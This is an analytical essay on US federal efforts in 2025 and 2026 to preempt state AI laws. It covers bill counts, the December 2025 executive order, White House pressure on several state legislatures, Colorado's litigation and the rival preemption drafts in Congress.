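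MultiState.ai's figures weaken the argument that the number of state AI bills justifies preemption. At the 2025 rates, a thousand bills would produce about two dozen laws that impose duties on private companies. MultiState.ai asked in its newsletter what federal officials were trying to preempt, and why, when most of the laws were so narrow. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also examined the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, and judged that roughly 40% of them were not really about AI and that no more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier AI development.

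In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) used MultiState.ai's count to rebut David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had cited 1,200 bills as evidence of a patchwork. Of 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, Hayden counted 33, in 12 states, that regulated developers or deployers. MultiState.ai's 26 laws from 2025 alone come from 13 states, so Hayden probably used a stricter test. Hayden also says the 26 laws directly regulate AI companies, but 16 of them are mandates on deployers, such as insurers and utilities.

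Supporters of preemption reply that one demanding law is enough if it comes from a large state. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that states cannot work as policy laboratories when companies everywhere have to follow the most aggressive state's rules. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the national standard because the state has a large market and many AI companies are based there.

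Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how Congress once overrode a single state's law, Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food, less than a month after it took effect. No other state had such a requirement in force, but about half the states had similar proposals pending, and the industry feared those states would follow Vermont. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that an outlier state law justifies preemption only if it is flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. In September 2025, they thought no state AI law met all of these conditions.

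SB 53, which Newsom signed soon afterwards, did spread to other states. New York aligned its RAISE Act closely with it, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law that adds outside audits from 2028. Engine, a group that represents startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set the standard for everyone. California also passed bills on AI auditors that year, which makes Frazier and Thierer's worry about audits better founded than it was in 2025. The supporters of preemption were therefore right that a few states could set national rules, though OpenAI's endorsement suggests that at least one large developer can accept them.

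This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies must follow fifty sets of rules. The Gulf Today opinion article *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026) argues that technology companies build to the strictest large state's standard nationwide. To the extent that they do, the complaint is about California's influence.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws fits the narrow laws on deployers better. Like Nebraska, Texas and Maryland have rules on AI in health insurance reviews, which they passed in 2025. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, and Maryland requires performance reviews and audits of the software. An insurer could probably comply in all three states by leaving denials to people and auditing its software, but it would first have to work out what each state requires.

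Another reply is that bills cost companies money before they pass, because someone has to read them, lobby on them and plan for them. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. MultiState.ai's public tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, says the firm follows bills for hundreds of clients, which suggests that companies think tracking is worth paying for, though it doesn't show how much they pay. A law can also cost companies money before it takes effect. Companies had two years to prepare for Colorado's SB 205 before the state replaced it with a lighter law in May 2026, so some probably spent money on duties that never applied.

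The count's most serious problem is that it gives every law the same weight. SB 53 and an Oregon law that stops nonhuman entities from using nurses' titles each count once. The count also omits older laws and agency rules because it covers only one year's bills. In 2025, for example, California finalised regulations on automated decisions and on discrimination by AI in employment, both of which create duties for businesses.

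Engine argues that the main burden for startups is inconsistency, since the rules can change with every state where a company has users. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, gives the example of Colorado and Utah, which required different disclosures, so companies would need a separate process for each. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that by September 2026, technology lobbyists were shifting from trying to block state laws to trying to make them more consistent.

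MultiState.ai's count is good evidence that states regulate companies much less than the number of bills suggests. It doesn't measure what the 26 laws cost or whether their benefits justify that cost. It is also a poor guide to how much the moratorium would have blocked, because the moratorium's text probably covered many of the deepfake laws that MultiState.ai counts as having no mandate.

### Laws enacted in 2026

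MultiState.ai does not appear to have published a total for laws enacted in 2026. A copy of its tracker page on Longterm Wiki (2026) gives 1,561 bills introduced in 45 states by March, more than in all of 2025. MultiState.ai's *Weekly Updates* give figures only for particular topics. For example, twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws by late June.

In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), who directs the New York University Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 state AI laws enacted in the first half of the year, down from 121 in the same period of 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen does not say how many of the new laws place duties on companies. In March, MultiState.ai's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) repeated that most state AI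 laws had little substance or no mandates for developers and deployers, but added that each session was focusing more on substantive policy.

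## Federal pressure on the states after the Senate vote

In March 2026, MultiState.ai identified three ways the Trump administration was trying to stop state AI laws: preemption by Congress, an executive order, and political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. A federal statute can make a state law unenforceable because the Constitution ranks federal law above state law. An executive order only instructs federal agencies, which can then sue a state, attach conditions to grants or write rules, within the limits of existing law. Political pressure has no legal force and works only if state officials give way, but it can stop a bill before it becomes law.

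### The defence bill and the executive order

By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to pass preemption, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The next day, Trump called on social media for a single federal standard. The defence bill would still need to clear the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but Congress passes one every year and few members like to vote against it.

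The opposition was much the same as in the summer. MultiState.ai reported criticism from the Republican governors of Florida, Utah and Arkansas, and Florida's Ron DeSantis called a moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech". Attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia warned Congress of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had called for national standards. MultiState.ai had expected the defence bill's language to be narrower than the moratorium and to focus on laws in Democratic states, such as California's SB 53, but Congress left preemption out of the bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

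Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also told the Department of Commerce to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose their BEAD non-deployment funds, the broadband money left over after paying to build networks. The order asked agencies to look for more grants they could withhold, and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to examine whether federal rules could displace state ones.

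The executive order does not repeal any state law. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, written for insurance agents, explains that the order gives the Justice Department no new powers and makes no state law easier to challenge. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law with their own rules, but only with authority from Congress. Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, doubted that the FCC or the FTC has enough authority. The FCC regulates telecommunications and has no clear power over AI development. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive acts, and its authority would probably conflict with a state AI law only if that law required a company to do something unfair or deceptive.

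In the December 16 issue of *Morning MultiState*, MultiState (2025) similarly called the order "essentially a memo from the head of the executive branch". The issue wrongly describes the threat as covering BEAD funding in general, when the order named only the non-deployment funds. It also misstates the FTC's task, which was to explain how far federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws, not to decide whether states had violated the commission's regulations.

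This unsigned article is probably the best available guide to Kramer's view of preemption, since the firm says he writes the newsletter. The writer says one national standard would "of course" be better than different state laws, but points out that no federal framework exists. The writer also defends the states' ability to correct their own mistakes. Colorado had delayed its broad AI law, and California had rewritten a vetoed safety bill with help from its former opponents. The article seems to favour a national standard in principle, but not removing state laws before Congress has written one. Kramer does not appear to have signed an article or been quoted on any federal preemption attempt after the Senate vote.

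The December article expected little immediate effect because the order's main tools were on "shaky legal grounds". The agencies' slow progress supports that expectation. Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), found that only the Justice Department met its March 11 deadline, setting up the task force on January 9. By late June, Commerce had not published its list, and the FCC could not start because its deadline ran from the list's release. The FTC did not propose its policy statement until July 1.

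The article also predicted "plenty of lawsuits challenging the EO". MultiState.ai had written in November that any order would surely end up in court. No prominent suit against the order seems to have followed, perhaps because the administration had not taken any money from a state. The main lawsuit of 2026 was against Colorado.

### Bills that stalled or shrank

The order affected state bills well before any agency carried it out. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, from April 2026, describes bills that stalled or lost their main provisions after federal pressure. The administration applied this pressure by lobbying state legislators and threatening to withhold money. The title is misleading because no federal law had preempted state AI laws.

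The evidence is clearest in Tennessee. Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, sponsored SB 2171, which would have regulated large frontier models and companion chatbots. Yager promoted the bill at a hearing on March 24, but two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models. Axios' *Scoop* quotes Yager, who as sponsor had little reason to invent the claim, telling a committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning.

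Nebraska's LB 1083, from Republican senator Tanya Storer, was also narrowed. It began as a bill on risk management and transparency, similar to the laws in California and New York, and ended up covering only chatbots. Sources told Axios that White House officials had pressed for changes in both states. A source familiar with the talks described them as part of broader conversations about the president's priorities. Storer didn't comment, so the evidence of federal influence is good but less direct than in Tennessee.

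Utah's HB 286, introduced by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have imposed transparency and child safety requirements on large AI developers. On February 15, the White House sent Utah lawmakers a one-line memo calling it "an unfixable bill", Mintz (2026) reports. The bill died, and Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*) that the memo had created enough confusion to doom it. McKay campaigns for child safety legislation and might be inclined to blame outsiders, but the timing supports her account.

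MultiState.ai reported that a broad AI liability bill in Missouri met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funds. PYMNTS reported that concern over nearly $1 billion in federal funding preceded the bill's defeat, and quoted its sponsor, state senator Joe Nicola, as "offended" by the president's threat. Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations* reported that the White House had also been in contact with Missouri lawmakers. However, Commerce had not yet said which laws were onerous, so nobody had shown that the bill would cost Missouri the funds. The threat's vagueness may have made it more effective, because legislators could not tell which bills were safe.

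The effect of federal pressure is less clear in Florida. Governor DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights passed the state Senate, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. If Perez already held that view, he might have blocked the bill anyway. The White House's position probably made it politically easier for him to oppose a governor of his own party.

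Virginia is the weakest of MultiState.ai's examples. MultiState.ai wrote that the threat to broadband money influenced lawmakers' decision to hold back. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* confirms that Democrats tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills, but says they did so only "partly" because of the money. Virginia had also resisted broad AI rules before, when a governor vetoed such a bill in 2025. The state still matters as an example because its Democratic majority had no party loyalty to Trump. Unlike political pressure, which works mainly on Republicans, a threat to funding can work on either party.

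Most state AI bills fail in any year, so a single failure needs no special explanation. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that legislators had already moved away from broad bills after earlier vetoes. MultiState.ai later blamed both federal pressure and industry opposition for the slow start to 2026. Federal pressure best explains the loss of the frontier model rules in Tennessee and Nebraska, and probably the failure of Utah's bill. In Missouri, it at least gave opponents a strong argument. It explains less of the outcome in Florida, and perhaps only a modest part of the outcome in Virginia.

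Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon AI bills. The December article's forecast that the order would have little immediate effect therefore looks wrong for Republican-led states. The forecast was based on the order's legal force, but the early effects were mostly political.

### Why chatbot bills did better

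MultiState.ai correctly predicted at the end of 2025 that chatbots would be a major focus in 2026, with an emphasis on children's safety. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had enacted companion chatbot laws by May 1, and more followed.

Its April article explained this by saying that the executive order "explicitly exempts child safety measures". That overstates the protection. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) explains that the exception applies to the legislation that the president's advisers were to recommend to Congress. It did not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from calling one onerous. According to the Associated Press, the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children, but this political assurance was not a legal exemption.

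The White House opposed Utah's HB 286 even though it had child safety provisions. Its opposition seems to have depended on whether a bill also regulated frontier developers. Yager described the amended Tennessee bill as covering "only chatbots" and said it did not regulate a company simply for being a frontier developer. Federal pressure therefore increased the number of chatbot bills by turning broader bills into narrow ones.

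Reports linking companion chatbots to self-harm and suicide also helped chatbot bills by giving legislators of both parties a specific harm to cite. The bills came to resemble each other, and MultiState.ai found that most required companies to disclose that the user was talking to an AI, have a protocol for suicidal users, and give minors extra protection. A company can meet these requirements by changing one product, and officials would find it hard to argue against them publicly.

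By May, however, the Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously advanced a federal chatbot bill that MultiState.ai thought could preempt the states' chatbot laws.

### Colorado in court

MultiState.ai wrote in March that only congressional preemption could fully stop the growth of state AI laws. Colorado's SB 205, the only state law the executive order named, is the obvious test of that claim because its opponents stopped it without an act of Congress.

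Before the federal government went to court, Colorado's legislature had already delayed the law until June 2026, and a working group organised by Governor Jared Polis had recommended a lighter replacement in March. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day the department joined, and the court fully blocked enforcement three days later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation article.

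Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on May 14, before the court had ruled on the merits of xAI's or the Justice Department's claims. The new law takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination and cuts back what developers must do, but requires companies to tell people about automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. EPIC, the privacy group, complained that the law removed important safety and testing requirements.

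MultiState.ai correctly forecast in November that Colorado would scale back the law before it took effect. The forecast suggests that local opposition would probably have been enough to bring this about. xAI's lawsuit may have made legislators hurry, since the Senate passed the replacement 34 to 1 within a month of the complaint, but they were working from a proposal that predated the lawsuit.

The task force's success in Colorado would be difficult to repeat everywhere. Jung points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, that the challenger must show the law is unconstitutional, and that the Justice Department had a private plaintiff to rely on in Colorado. Private challengers have also persuaded federal courts to block political deepfake laws in California and Hawaii over possible free speech violations. But a court that blocks one state AI law cannot stop the legislature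 from passing another, and Colorado still has an AI law.

MultiState.ai's claim holds if it refers to the growth of state AI laws as a whole, but it is less convincing as a prediction about what Congress would achieve. In November, MultiState.ai expected states to find "clever ways" to regulate AI even after preemption, and thought most state laws would be borderline cases for the courts to decide. An act of Congress would probably slow the growth of these laws but not stop it entirely, unless the act covered far more than the bills now under discussion.

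In September, MultiState.ai wrote that federal threats had "proved ineffective", noting that Commerce had missed its deadlines and no lawsuits had been filed. The Associated Press had similarly seen no sign by June that the White House had gone to court or withheld money. The Justice Department did join xAI's suit rather than start its own, but MultiState.ai's assessment omits the task force's main success and is hard to reconcile with its own April reporting from Tennessee and Missouri.

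### New York and Illinois

The threats did not stop New York or Illinois from enacting AI laws. New York enacted its RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, more than four months after the White House helped defeat Utah's bill. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

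Both laws regulate frontier developers, as did the provisions that the White House had persuaded Tennessee and Nebraska to drop. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois bill's Democratic sponsor, dismissed the threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent". The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republicans voting for rules that their counterparts elsewhere had given up under pressure from Trump. The difference may be that the Democratic majority would have passed the bill anyway, so a Republican vote against it would have achieved little.

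MultiState.ai's November forecast that states were unlikely to give up regulating AI was therefore mostly right. The exceptions were largely in Republican-led states, though several legislatures in those states turned to regulating chatbots.

### Proposals in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the administration returned to Congress with a four-page *National Policy Framework*, asking for a law to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". According to the National Law Review, the proposal would spare generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers, as well as rules on zoning and on a state's own use of AI. States could not regulate AI development, or penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. The framework is a recommendation and has no legal effect.

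Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* makes a strong objection to the phrase "undue burden". Courts already use a similar test under the Constitution's Commerce Clause to decide whether a state law interferes too much with interstate trade, but they weigh the burden on commerce against the law's local benefits. Under the framework, only the burden on AI counts, so a law could fail however much good it did. The exception for generally applicable laws is also unclear. A state that requires bias audits of hiring software is applying an ordinary rule against discrimination, but the audit requirement is specific to AI. The framework does not explain which of these determines whether the exception applies.

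The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. MultiState.ai described it as the first legislative text for a federal AI framework that Congress could consider. It covered consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property, and would preempt state laws that conflicted with its provisions. The draft addressed her earlier objection to losing state protections for children and artists with nothing to replace them, because it offered federal protections. Axios' *Scoop* reported that by June she was negotiating with the White House to combine preemption with bills on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification.

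Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a rival draft in the House on June 4. Their Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use or deployment of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace California's rule on publishing summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarks. The draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards.

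This proposal was much narrower than the moratorium. It would have left in place most of the deepfake and chatbot laws, and the rules on insurers and employers. It would also have replaced the state duties it removed with federal ones. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The draft still met strong opposition. State leaders feared losing the power to regulate AI, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling, leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Carson's argument is the strongest one against the draft, because the draft's safety standards closely resembled what the three states already required.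 Supporters could reply that the preemption would end after three years, though that is a long time in AI.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower still. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules for deployers and users, as well as protections for minors. On November 19, Trahan published an explanation that called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one. That would meet Carson's objection, but companies would get less of what they wanted because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Someone would also have to decide which of two different laws is more protective.

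By the start of December 2026, Congress had not enacted a general preemption of state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so a broad moratorium is unlikely to pass in the next Congress. In the states, MultiState.ai expects Democratic gains in the November elections to bring stronger AI safety laws in California, New Mexico, Oregon, Massachusetts and Maryland. Texas lawmakers have already filed more than 30 AI bills for the session that opens on January 12, including proposals on safety oversight and on reporting incidents involving rogue AI.
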